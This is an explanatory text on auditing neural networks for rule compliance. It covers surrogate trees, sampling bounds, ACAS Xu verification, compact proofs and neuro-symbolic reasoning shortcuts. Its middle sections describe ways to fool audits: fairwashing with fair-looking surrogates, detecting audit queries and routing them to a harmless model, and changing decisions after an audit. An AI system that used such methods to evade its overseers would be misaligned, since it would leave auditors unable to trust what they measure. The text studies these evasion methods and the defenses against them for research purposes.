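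1. It runs the training cases through the network and labels each one with the network's decision, right or wrong.
2. It starts with a single node that holds all the cases.
3. It invents further claimants until the node has at least 1,000 cases, and gets the network's decision on each. Lower in the tree, the new claimants must satisfy every test on the path above. On the branch for spouses with little capital, each one is a spouse with little capital, and TREPAN draws the other inputs at random.
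4. It picks the single test that best separates "yes" from "no", then tries to improve it by adding conditions to make an M-of-N test. "Is the spouse" might become "at least 2 of {is the spouse, is in the UK}".
5. It checks whether the network gives the same decision throughout each new branch. If so, the branch ends there.
6. Among the remaining branches, it next splits the one with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is how often the tree's current answer there matches the network's.
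7. It stops when the tree reaches a set size, which was 15 splits in the experiments.

Step 3 is TREPAN's main advantage over ordinary tree learning. An ordinary program has fewer examples as it moves down the tree, so it chooses the lower splits on little evidence. TREPAN can always get more examples by querying the network.

The score in step 6 is the share of all inputs that fall in a branch and on which the tree and the network disagree. Suppose the network breaks a rule on 1% of inputs, all in one branch, and the tree doesn't reproduce these violations but matches the network on the rest of the branch. That branch scores 0.01. A branch that contains half of all inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits it first. The tree may well reach its size limit before TREPAN splits the branch with the violations.

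Step 5 can also miss exceptions. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives the number of unanimous answers needed to end a branch as z²(1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate and z depends on the confidence required. The experiments used 5% tolerance and 95% confidence, which requires 52 answers. About 59% of the time, 52 random queries would miss an exception that affects 1% of the inputs in a branch. The version of TREPAN in Craven's thesis lowers this risk by collecting a minimum sample before it labels a branch.

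### Which inputs the queries cover

Craven doubted that a small tree could describe most networks accurately across all possible inputs, so he designed TREPAN to be most accurate on inputs likely to occur in practice. The program estimates how often each value of each input occurs in the training data, then uses those estimates to draw each input's value independently of the others.

Drawing each input's value separately ignores any connection between inputs, and this can help an auditor. Suppose the four kinds of recorded day were equally common for the alarm that had learned to respond only to flicker. Smoke and heat were then each present on half the days, and flicker on a quarter. If TREPAN draws the three independently, 3/16 of its queries have smoke and heat without flicker, and another 3/16 have flicker but not both smoke and heat. The alarm therefore violates its rule on 3/8 of the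 queries, although the records contain no violations.

Craven regarded the missing connections as a limitation, and the thesis version partly restores them. It re-estimates the values from the training cases that reach a branch if those cases differ significantly from the ones higher up. Every recorded day with smoke and heat also had flicker, so every query on the branch for smoke and heat would include flicker, and none would expose the fault. More realistic queries probably give a better tree for ordinary cases, but an auditor also needs unrealistic ones, such as smoke and heat without flicker.

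### Fidelity on four tasks

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on diagnosing heart disease, recognizing promoters and protein-coding regions in DNA, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. The promoter data were a larger and harder version of the set Towell and Shavlik used. All the percentages below come from cases held back from training.

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Splits in the tree | Network errors the tree repeats |
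|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 83% |

These are good results for such small trees. On protein coding, C4.5, a standard program that learned directly from the data, built a tree with 155 splits that was slightly less accurate.

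Craven and Shavlik do not report the last column, but it follows from the others. Each task has only two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Adding their error rates therefore counts each disagreement once and each shared error twice. For promoters, the network's error rate of 9.4% and the tree's 12.4% add up to 21.8%. Subtracting the 14.3% of cases where the two disagree leaves 7.5%, which counts each shared error twice. Both are therefore wrong on 3.75% of cases, or 40% of the network's errors.

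As with the rules that MofN extracted, a tree's overall fidelity is a poor guide to the share of its network's errors that it misses. The protein-coding tree has nearly the same fidelity as the heart-disease tree, but it misses over 40% of its network's errors, while the heart-disease tree misses about 10%.

### What 99% fidelity leaves open

If a network breaks its given rule on 1% of inputs, the rule itself, used as a surrogate for the network, has 99% fidelity. That is higher than the fidelity of any of the four trees above, but an audit of this surrogate would find no violations.

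If a surrogate always satisfies the rule, the network can violate it only where the two disagree, so the network's violation rate on the inputs used to measure fidelity is at most 1 − fidelity. Even so, a fidelity of 95.9%, like the voting tree's, allows up to 4,100 violations in every 100,000 decisions.

An auditor who can work out the correct answer to each query doesn't need a surrogate to count violations, because it is simpler to send the network random inputs and compare its answers with the rule. If n independent queries produce no violation, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n. This is because, at a violation rate of p, the chance of seeing no violations in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A thousand queries with no violations therefore show, at that confidence, that the rate is below about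 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

Drug researchers use the same "rule of three" when a trial finds no case of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases does not show that a drug is safe from the effect, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. For a network, that means asking whether the auditor would have recognized a violation.

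The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, with n as the number of cases in the subgroup. If 3,000 random benefit claims produce no violation, the overall violation rate is probably below 0.1%. If only 60 of those claimants were women aged 60 to 64, the upper limit on the rate for that group is 5%.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the queries, not for a different population or for inputs chosen by someone searching for violations. Weiss and colleagues' directed search, for example, quickly found violations that random sampling had missed.

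### When the inputs are unfamiliar

Fidelity measured on familiar inputs may not hold on unfamiliar ones. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict California house prices, using only homes in the middle 80% of the income range. He then fitted a linear surrogate, a weighted sum of the inputs, to the network's predictions. He measured fidelity as the share of the variation in those predictions that the surrogate reproduced.

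Fidelity was about 0.65 in the middle range but only 0.289 for the tenth of homes with the lowest incomes. Part of the drop may come from the measure, because the same absolute error lowers the score more if the network's predictions vary less within a group. For the tenth with the highest incomes, the network's typical error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, but fidelity stayed at about 0.65 and so did not reveal the loss of accuracy.

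Eshbaugh also tried predicting medical insurance costs. The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but explained only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a weighted sum fitted directly to the costs. The network was more accurate than the weighted sum because of the small part of its behavior that the surrogate missed. A similarly small part could contain a network's rule violations.

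Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found similar gaps when they simplified a network's internals. They trained small transformers on nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep, and tested how accurately the models predicted closing brackets. The models were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

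The researchers then simplified the vectors that a model's second attention layer compares to select which earlier bracket to attend to. With four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements the two often differed, although the original was still almost always right. An auditor who relied on the simplified model would have predicted failures that the original did not have.

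Another simplification made the layer look at only one earlier bracket. This version matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original and so would have hidden some of the original's errors. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification can keep coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones that matter only on harder inputs.

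The test was repeated on models trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but showed no clear drop on more deeply nested Java. The match suffered most when the simplified part was an attention head (a part of an attention layer) that seemed to copy words from earlier in the code. Simplifying it cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. A simplified description may therefore still hold on new inputs, but an auditor can't assume so without checking it against the original.

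### Choosing a surrogate that looks fair

The gaps between surrogate and network described so far were accidental, but Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a company could create one on purpose. In their scenario, a group of people complain about a model's decisions and demand an explanation. The company answers with a surrogate that closely matches those decisions but is fairer than the model. The researchers called this "fairwashing".

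The rule was demographic parity, which requires a model to give favorable decisions to different groups at the same rate. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates. Because the rule concerns rates, no single decision violates it, and changing relatively few decisions can make a violation disappear. Suppose a bank's model decides on loans for 500 men and 500 women.

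| | Men approved | Women approved | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) | 0.20 |
| Surrogate | 150 (30%) | 150 (30%) | 0 |

If the surrogate refuses 50 of the men the model approved and approves 50 of the women the model refused, the two disagree on 100 of the 1,000 people. The surrogate therefore has 90% fidelity, yet it looks perfectly fair.

The researchers' program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists, which are sequences of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. It looks for lists that minimize

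(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Raising β favors fairer lists, and raising λ favors shorter ones. For each dataset, the researchers tried 12 combinations of the two settings and produced 50 lists with each. They kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, then chose the one with the highest fidelity.

| | Adult Income | ProPublica Recidivism |
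|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 32,561 | 6,167 |
| Prediction | Earns over $50,000 | Reoffends within two years |
| Groups compared by | Gender | Race |
| Unfairness of the model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the rule list | 90.8% | 74.8% |

The models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, though further tests on Adult Income also found usable rule lists for a neural network. The Adult Income result is worrying because the surrogate's 90.8% agreement with the model is in the range that Craven and Shavlik reported for honest trees. The recidivism result is weaker because a surrogate that disagrees with the model on a quarter of cases should make an auditor suspicious.

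FairML, a tool that ranks inputs by their influence, did not expose the rule lists. Gender was the second most influential input in the income model but the least influential in its rule list. In the recidivism data, race fell from 5th place in the model to 13th in the rule list.

LaundryML could also explain decisions for one person at a time. The researchers tried this for 2,634 women whom the income model had rated as low earners and whose most similar cases showed a gap between men and women. With β at its highest setting, LaundryML found a rule list for each woman that matched the model's decision and showed no unfairness among the similar cases. Such an individual explanation is therefore very weak evidence about the model as a whole.

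### How widely it works

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues repeated the attack on four datasets and four types of model, including deep neural networks. They used four measures of unfairness and three kinds of surrogate. The surrogates in the table use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a yes-or-no answer. Each was less than half as unfair as the model it described.

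| Dataset | Fidelity above |
|---|---|
| Adult Income | 92% |
| Bank marketing | 96% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 81% |
| Credit card default | 90% |

The credit card result means little, because those models had unfairness of only 0.01 to 0.04 to begin with. COMPAS is the hardest case, where the deep network had a 0.28 gap in favorable decisions.

When Aïvodji and colleagues tested fairwashed surrogates on people the company had not seen, fidelity and unfairness stayed similar, so this test may not expose them. The surrogates also often kept their fidelity when the company replaced its model, since models trained on the same data tend to make similar decisions. One that matched a deep network on 95% of cases matched three other types of model on 93% to 95%. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a drop in fidelity as a warning.

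One suggested test is to measure the range of unfairness among all surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If some of them look fair and others look unfair, the fidelity of any one surrogate is weak evidence of whether the model is fair. This range was wider for Adult Income than for COMPAS, so the income model was easier to fairwash.

### Comparing the surrogate's errors across groups

A better test may be to compare the surrogate's error rates between groups. In the loan example, the surrogate refuses a quarter of the men the model approved but none of the women it approved. It also approves an eighth of the women the model refused but none of the men it refused. A surrogate that isn't hiding a violation should have more similar error rates for men and women.

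*Washing The Unwashable*, by Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, uses this idea in a detector called FRAUD-Detect. For each group, the detector calculates how often the surrogate matches the model's approvals and refusals and how often it reverses them. It then reduces the difference between the groups to a single number and reports fairwashing if that number exceeds a threshold. The auditor needs only the decisions people received and the surrogate's answers for the same people, so the company doesn't have to give access to the model.

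The threshold is hard to choose because even a surrogate built without intent to deceive understates unfairness. Suppose that, in both groups, a surrogate copies 90% of the model's approvals and turns 5% of its refusals into approvals. In the loan example, it approves 195 men and 110 women, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.17. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, some understatement is unavoidable when the model is unfair and the surrogate's error rates are equal in both groups. The detector must allow for this ordinary error and still catch deliberate understatement.

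On COMPAS, the detector's output rose about fourfold when Shamsabadi and colleagues halved the unfairness of decision trees that imitated a random forest. They also tested the case of a company that knows about the detector and tries to stay below its threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could make a model with a gap of 0.214 look completely fair, but with a threshold of 0.1, the lowest gap it could show was 0.107, half the true gap. They call the detector robust based on results like these, although *Fairwashing* had counted a reduction of that size as a success for the attacker.

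*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that large differences in fidelity between groups can suggest fairwashing, but that some difference is inevitable with any imperfect surrogate.

### Models that recognize or outlast an audit

A company can also interfere with the queries. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack on SHAP and LIME, which query a model with many altered versions of real cases. The attacker adds a detector that spots the altered inputs and sends them to a harmless model, while real people still get decisions from the biased model. TREPAN could be vulnerable to the same attack because it draws input values separately, which often produces unrealistic cases.

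*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) re-created this attack to test AXE, a score for the quality of explanations. AXE always rated the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. But an auditor may have only one explanation, and would then have to judge whether its score is suspiciously low without a correct explanation to compare it with.

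Some audits rely on data that the company supplies, and the company can choose a sample that makes its model look fair. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) counts a sample as manipulated if it fails any of several statistical tests that compare it with the original data. With four tests at 95% confidence, an honest sample could fail at least one up to 20% of the time, so a failed test justifies investigating but doesn't prove fraud.

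*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) formalizes a defense in which auditors use what they already know about the task. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) summarize earlier research and write that such knowledge can help if the company does not have it, but offers little protection if it is public.

Verma and colleagues also calculate how much a company can change after an audit. In their setup, the company must keep its decisions on the audited cases but may change all the others. They prove that the gap between groups can always grow by at least

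(N − B) ÷ (size of the larger group),

where B is the number of audited cases and N is the number of people whose decisions the company could change to widen the gap. In the loan example, the company could approve the 300 men it had refused and refuse the 100 women it had approved, so N is 400. If the auditor checks 100 people, the gap can still grow by 300 ÷ 500 = 0.6, from 0.20 to 0.80. Even this assumes that the auditor chose the most useful 100 people to check.

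The calculation also assumes that the company can deploy a model with any pattern of decisions the company wants. When Verma and colleagues tried the attack with logistic regression and neural networks, the gap grew less than in theory. Auditing more cases reduced the growth further but did not eliminate it.

The 3/n bound doesn't help here because it applies only to the queried model, which the company may since have replaced. To apply the bound to the model in use, an auditor would need to draw a new random sample from decisions the company has already made about real people. The company can't change those decisions after it learns which ones the auditor picked.

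## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks checked by proof

Random queries can show that violations are probably rare, but they can't rule them out. For some networks and rules, a program called a verifier can either prove that the network obeys the rule on every input in a given range, even an infinite one, or find an input for which it breaks the rule. The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

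### A table replaced by 45 networks

ACAS Xu was designed to look up its advice in a large table. Seven values describe each encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The system chooses among "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn.

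The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it, one for each combination of previous advisory and time setting. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers, and together they need less than 3 megabytes (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). A network scores each of the five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

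The rules in this case are a lookup table, which the networks learned from examples. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulated flights. But *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the tables state by state. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" entries but only 57% to 70% of the entries that call for a turn. Part of the mismatch may come from a difference in versions, since the tables in the comparison have ten time settings and the networks have nine. An overall agreement rate would have hidden most of the mismatch, because most of the table's entries are "clear of conflict".

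### Proving a rule by hand

The networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is either on or off. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network becomes a set of linear formulas. Standard software can then quickly check whether any input with that pattern breaks the rule by solving a system of linear inequalities.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input x, two hidden units a and b, and an output y:

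a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

Suppose the rule is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A verifier looks for a violation under each pattern.

| Units on | Required input | Output | Can y exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only | x ≥ 0 | x | No, because x ≤ 1 |
| b only | x ≤ 0 | −x | No, because x ≥ −1 |
| Both | x = 0 | 0 | No |
| Neither | x = 0 | 0 | No |

No pattern allows a violation, so the rule holds for every x in the range. If the rule were "y equals x", the second row would give a counterexample, because x = −0.5 produces y = 0.5. The paper describes this network's output as always identical to its input, which is true only when x is not negative, and a verifier would have caught this error.

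A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to try one by one. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method for solving linear inequalities. It lets a unit's input and output disagree for a while and repairs them as it goes. For example, it can search for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5:

1. It starts with every value at 0. The output is too low, so it raises y to 0.5.
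2. Since y = a + b, it raises a to 0.5. The sum entering that unit is still 0, so the unit's input and output now disagree.
3. It raises the sum to 0.5, which requires x = 0.5.
4. The sum entering the other unit is now −0.5, so b = 0 is correct. Everything fits, and the search ends.

Reluplex did not need separate on and off cases here, but in the main experiments it split a unit into those two cases only after five repairs had failed to settle it. It also tracked the range of possible values for each unit's sum, because a unit whose sum can never be positive must be off. Once Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, tracking these ranges often settled all the others.

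### Which properties held

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Property 3, for instance, requires that a network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Property 8 requires the network to output "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left".

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
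|---|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | 45 | held on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2: in similar cases, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4: no "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead | 42 each | held on all | 11 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: consistent advice in one region | 1 each | held | 5 to 50 hours each |
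| 7: no strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | no answer | ran out of time |
| 8: "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | failed | 11 hours |

The network disagreed with the table on the counterexample to property 8, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They judged the violation of property 2 acceptable, which means that the fault lay in the property. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away.

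Boniol and colleagues later checked the ten properties on the tables and found that properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 fail for some values of the previous advice. This contradicts the Reluplex results less than it seems to, because their method keeps only the winning advisory, while properties 1 and 2 concern scores, and Reluplex had tested properties 5 and 7 on one network each. But a network that copied the tables perfectly would still violate some of the properties, so someone has to decide whether an audit should treat the tables or the properties as the rules.

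They also propose replacing the networks with binary decision diagrams, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests and share repeated parts. A diagram reproduces each 944-megabyte table's advice exactly in under 3 megabytes. It can't yet handle several intruders at once, because that requires the scores.

### From one decision to a whole flight

Each property concerns a single decision, but a collision usually results from many. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore combined the networks with equations for how the aircraft move. They started from situations with the aircraft within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, and worked backward to see whether the networks' advice could have led to them.

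The experiments made the task easy for the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. The search still found collision courses, usually in less than a minute. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the advice turned it back. The experiments tested only the networks, not the table, so they don't show whether the networks introduced these failures or learned them from the table.

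Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a modified system that rounds its inputs to a grid. They also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations in which the vertical separation changed during the encounter. The average was 0.07 collisions per batch, so at least 93 batches had none.

### How hard the problem is

Wurm proves that checking a rule on a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. You can confirm a violation quickly by solving the inequalities for the right on-off pattern, but no known method can always rule violations out quickly. "Complete" means that such a method would also quickly solve every other problem in co-NP, including proving that a logical formula can never be true.

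The proof turns a logic problem into a network. The problem is to decide whether a formula such as "(p or q or not r) and (not p or q or s)" is true for some choice of true and false for its letters.

1. Each letter becomes an input between 0 and 1.
2. The network computes two values for each letter. The value for "p" rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0.5 to 1, and the value for "not p" rises as the input goes from 0.5 down to 0. At most one of them is above 0.
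3. For each bracket, the network adds the three values and caps the total at 1.
4. It adds up the brackets, subtracts one less than the number of brackets, and replaces a negative result with 0.

The output reaches 1 only if every bracket reaches 1. The rule "the output stays below 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula can never be true, so any fast method for checking the rule would also quickly decide whether the formula can be true.

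This result concerns the worst case. It implies that any method will probably fail on some networks, but few people train a network to encode a logical puzzle. For property 1, Reluplex split units about 1.5 million times across all the networks, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰.

Most leading verifiers now save work by calculating bounds. In the two-unit network, if x is between −1 and 1, then a and b are each between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1. If the verifier splits the range at 0, one unit is off in each half, so y is at most 1 in both, which completes the proof. The verifiers use tighter bounds than the ones in this example and process many such pieces at once on graphics processors.

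Wurm also considers whether a set of rules makes sense as a whole. A set is consistent if some network could obey all of its rules, and exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input. The rule "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" is consistent but not exhaustive, because it allows any output for positive x. Adding "if x is between −1 and 1, the output is 1" makes the set contradictory, because the two rules require different outputs at x = 0. A program that extracts contradictory rules from a network has certainly made a mistake. But for ordinary if-then rules, detecting a contradiction or a gap is also co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as checking a rule.

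Wurm proves that a finite set of if-then or M-of-N rules can be both consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network only if the network gives the same output for every input. Otherwise, the output varies within some small region where the same rules apply throughout, and shifting the inputs slightly within that region gives a different network that still satisfies every rule. The theorem concerns exact numerical outputs, so rules could still determine which advisory the network selects. The ten ACAS Xu properties are far from determining that, and a network could satisfy all of them and still depart from the table elsewhere.

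### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 24 sets in the July 2026 round.

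The ACAS Xu problems have become easy. The competition organizers used 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three verifiers settled all of them, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. Across the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 and gave no wrong answers.

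α,β-CROWN proved all 18 rules for the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million weights, but each rule covers only small changes to the pixels of one picture. Transformers are harder to verify. On two small ones with two or three layers, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 rules. A verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but a program that always answered "holds" would have received the same score. The problem set's designers had removed most cases with violations, and they warn that the set may not expose faulty verifiers.

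Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. A claimed violation is easy to check by running the network on the input, but a claimed proof is harder, so the organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can verify. Rounding also causes errors, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while real networks round at every step.

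### Why "be honest" doesn't fit

A verifier needs the rule as a mathematical condition on inputs and outputs, such as "if the intruder is in this region, 'clear of conflict' must not have the lowest score." "Be honest" is not such a condition, because whether an answer is honest depends on what the words mean and what the model takes to be true, and nobody has a formula for either. An auditor could require the answer "yes" to one exact question, but that would test almost nothing about honesty in general.

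One set of problems in the competition comes fairly close to an honesty rule, since it partly concerns chatbots that must disclose that they are not human when someone asks. A language model first turns the user's sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers shortened to 30. A small network with 128 hidden units then classifies the sentence as such a question or not. For each known question, the designers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box around their numbers. The rule requires the network to classify every point in the box as such a question.

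Together with similar rules for medical questions, this gave 1,080 problems. The rule holds in 418 of them and fails in 662. Even where a rule holds, a new rewording might fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or show whether the chatbot then tells the truth.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

General-purpose verifiers can check a network without an explanation of how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an explanation could make proofs shorter. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could run every one and use the result as a benchmark.

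They found that the models attend far more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, and then copy whatever they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore focus on inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assume the worst case for the order and for how the remaining numbers combine.

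| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Use the separate parts of the mechanism | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The guarantee is still weak for an audit because it allows violations on up to 4.7% of inputs. About 64 random queries without an error would support a similar limit, though with 95% confidence rather than the certainty of a proof.

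The shortest proofs guarantee much less because each model contains small irregularities that the explanation leaves out. In practice these mostly cancel or have no effect, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the most harmful way. Gross and colleagues call them "structureless errors" and identify them as the main obstacle. The problem is likely to get worse in deeper networks, where errors from one layer feed into the next.

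Compact proofs may be more useful for testing explanations. If someone claims that a network follows a certain procedure, a proof based on that claim has to assume that everything else in the network has the worst possible effect, so a false or incomplete explanation tends to give a weak guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for testing explanations and cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. Compact proofs could help an auditor test whether a network implements its rules, while verifiers like Reluplex test only whether it complies with them.

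## Driving networks that obey traffic rules with the wrong concepts

The ACAS Xu networks receive distances, angles and speeds, so a rule about an intruder directly ahead translates easily into a condition on their inputs. Traffic laws are harder to translate because they refer to pedestrians and red lights, but a camera supplies only pixels. One solution is a neuro-symbolic system, in which a neural network predicts concepts such as "pedestrian" from the image and a layer of fixed logic applies the traffic rules to those concepts.

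Training can't alter the rules in the logic layer, but it can change what the concepts stand for. For example, the output named "pedestrian" may end up detecting red lights.

### Fixed rules, learned concepts

In DeepProbLog, one of the best-known neuro-symbolic systems, the network gives each concept a probability, and the logic layer adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts that lead to each action. Suppose the rule is to stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the network gives 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian". The probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

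The training data usually give only the correct action for each image, because labeling every concept is expensive. Training therefore adjusts the network until the actions are right, and nothing in the data shows which output should detect pedestrians.

The table shows a network that has swapped the two concepts. The last two columns add a rule that ambulances in an emergency should ignore red lights and stop only for pedestrians. This rule is adapted from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023).

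| Pedestrian | Red light | Correct action | Swapped network | Correct action in an emergency | Swapped network in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | go | go | go | go |
| no | yes | stop | stop | go | stop |
| yes | no | stop | stop | stop | **go** |
| yes | yes | stop | stop | stop | stop |

The swapped network acts correctly in every possible case under the original rule, so no test of its actions under that rule can reveal the swap. Under the ambulance rule, it acts incorrectly in two of the four cases, and in one of them it drives at a pedestrian. Its explanations are wrong even in ordinary traffic, since it would give a red light as the reason for stopping for a pedestrian.

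### Defining and counting shortcuts

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) introduced the name "reasoning shortcut" for this problem. Marconato and colleagues then defined a shortcut as a way of assigning concepts to images that meets two conditions:

L(p, D, K) = the highest value any network can reach, and p(C | X) ≠ p\*(G | X).

L measures how much probability the system gives to the correct actions in the training data D under the rules K. C stands for the reported concepts, G for the true ones and X for the image. A network with a shortcut already has the best possible score, so further training on the same objective does not steer it away from the shortcut.

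To count shortcuts, they describe a network as a table α that turns each true combination of concepts g into a reported combination α(g). If β(g) is the action that the rules require for g, the table fits the data when

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

This assumes that each image has definite concepts and that these determine the action. One of the tables that fit is correct, and the rest are shortcuts.

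If the training data contain every combination of concepts and the network can learn any table, each action that follows from n combinations multiplies the number of tables that produce the right actions by nⁿ. In the driving example, "go" follows from one combination and "stop" from three, which gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27 tables, of which 26 are shortcuts. The swap is one of them. In another, the network outputs "red light" whenever either concept is present and never outputs "pedestrian". With the ambulance rule, that network would drive on when a pedestrian is present, whether or not the light is red.

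The number of tables that fit the rules grows very quickly. BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images, has 21 yes-or-no concepts and four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right). For this dataset, Marconato and colleagues' formula gives a 904-digit number of tables.

### When only the correct concepts fit

Shortcuts disappear if every combination of concepts leads to a different answer. Driving rules can't meet this condition, because they reduce many situations to a few actions.

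Restricting what each output can respond to can also help. Suppose the "pedestrian" output could respond only to pedestrians, and the "red light" output only to red lights. When neither is present, the car must go, so both outputs must be off. When only a pedestrian is present, the car must stop, so the "pedestrian" output must be on, and likewise for red lights. This would rule out all 26 shortcuts. But to build such a network, the designer would first have to isolate the pedestrians in each image, which is much of the original problem.

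With handwritten digits this is easy, because each digit can have its own image. In a standard test, the system is given two digits and learns only from their sum. If the same network classifies each digit separately, its outputs for two 4s must add up to 8, so it has to classify a 4 as 4. A network that processes both images together can swap the digits, or output 3 and 5 for two 4s, as long as the total is right.

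Marconato and colleagues trained networks on all 100 pairs of digits until they had 30 nearly perfect ones for each of three systems. When one network read both images together, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog networks learned a shortcut, as did 82.9% of those using Semantic Loss, which treats the rules as a training penalty, and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks, whose logic allows degrees of truth. When the images were read separately, none of the networks learned a shortcut.

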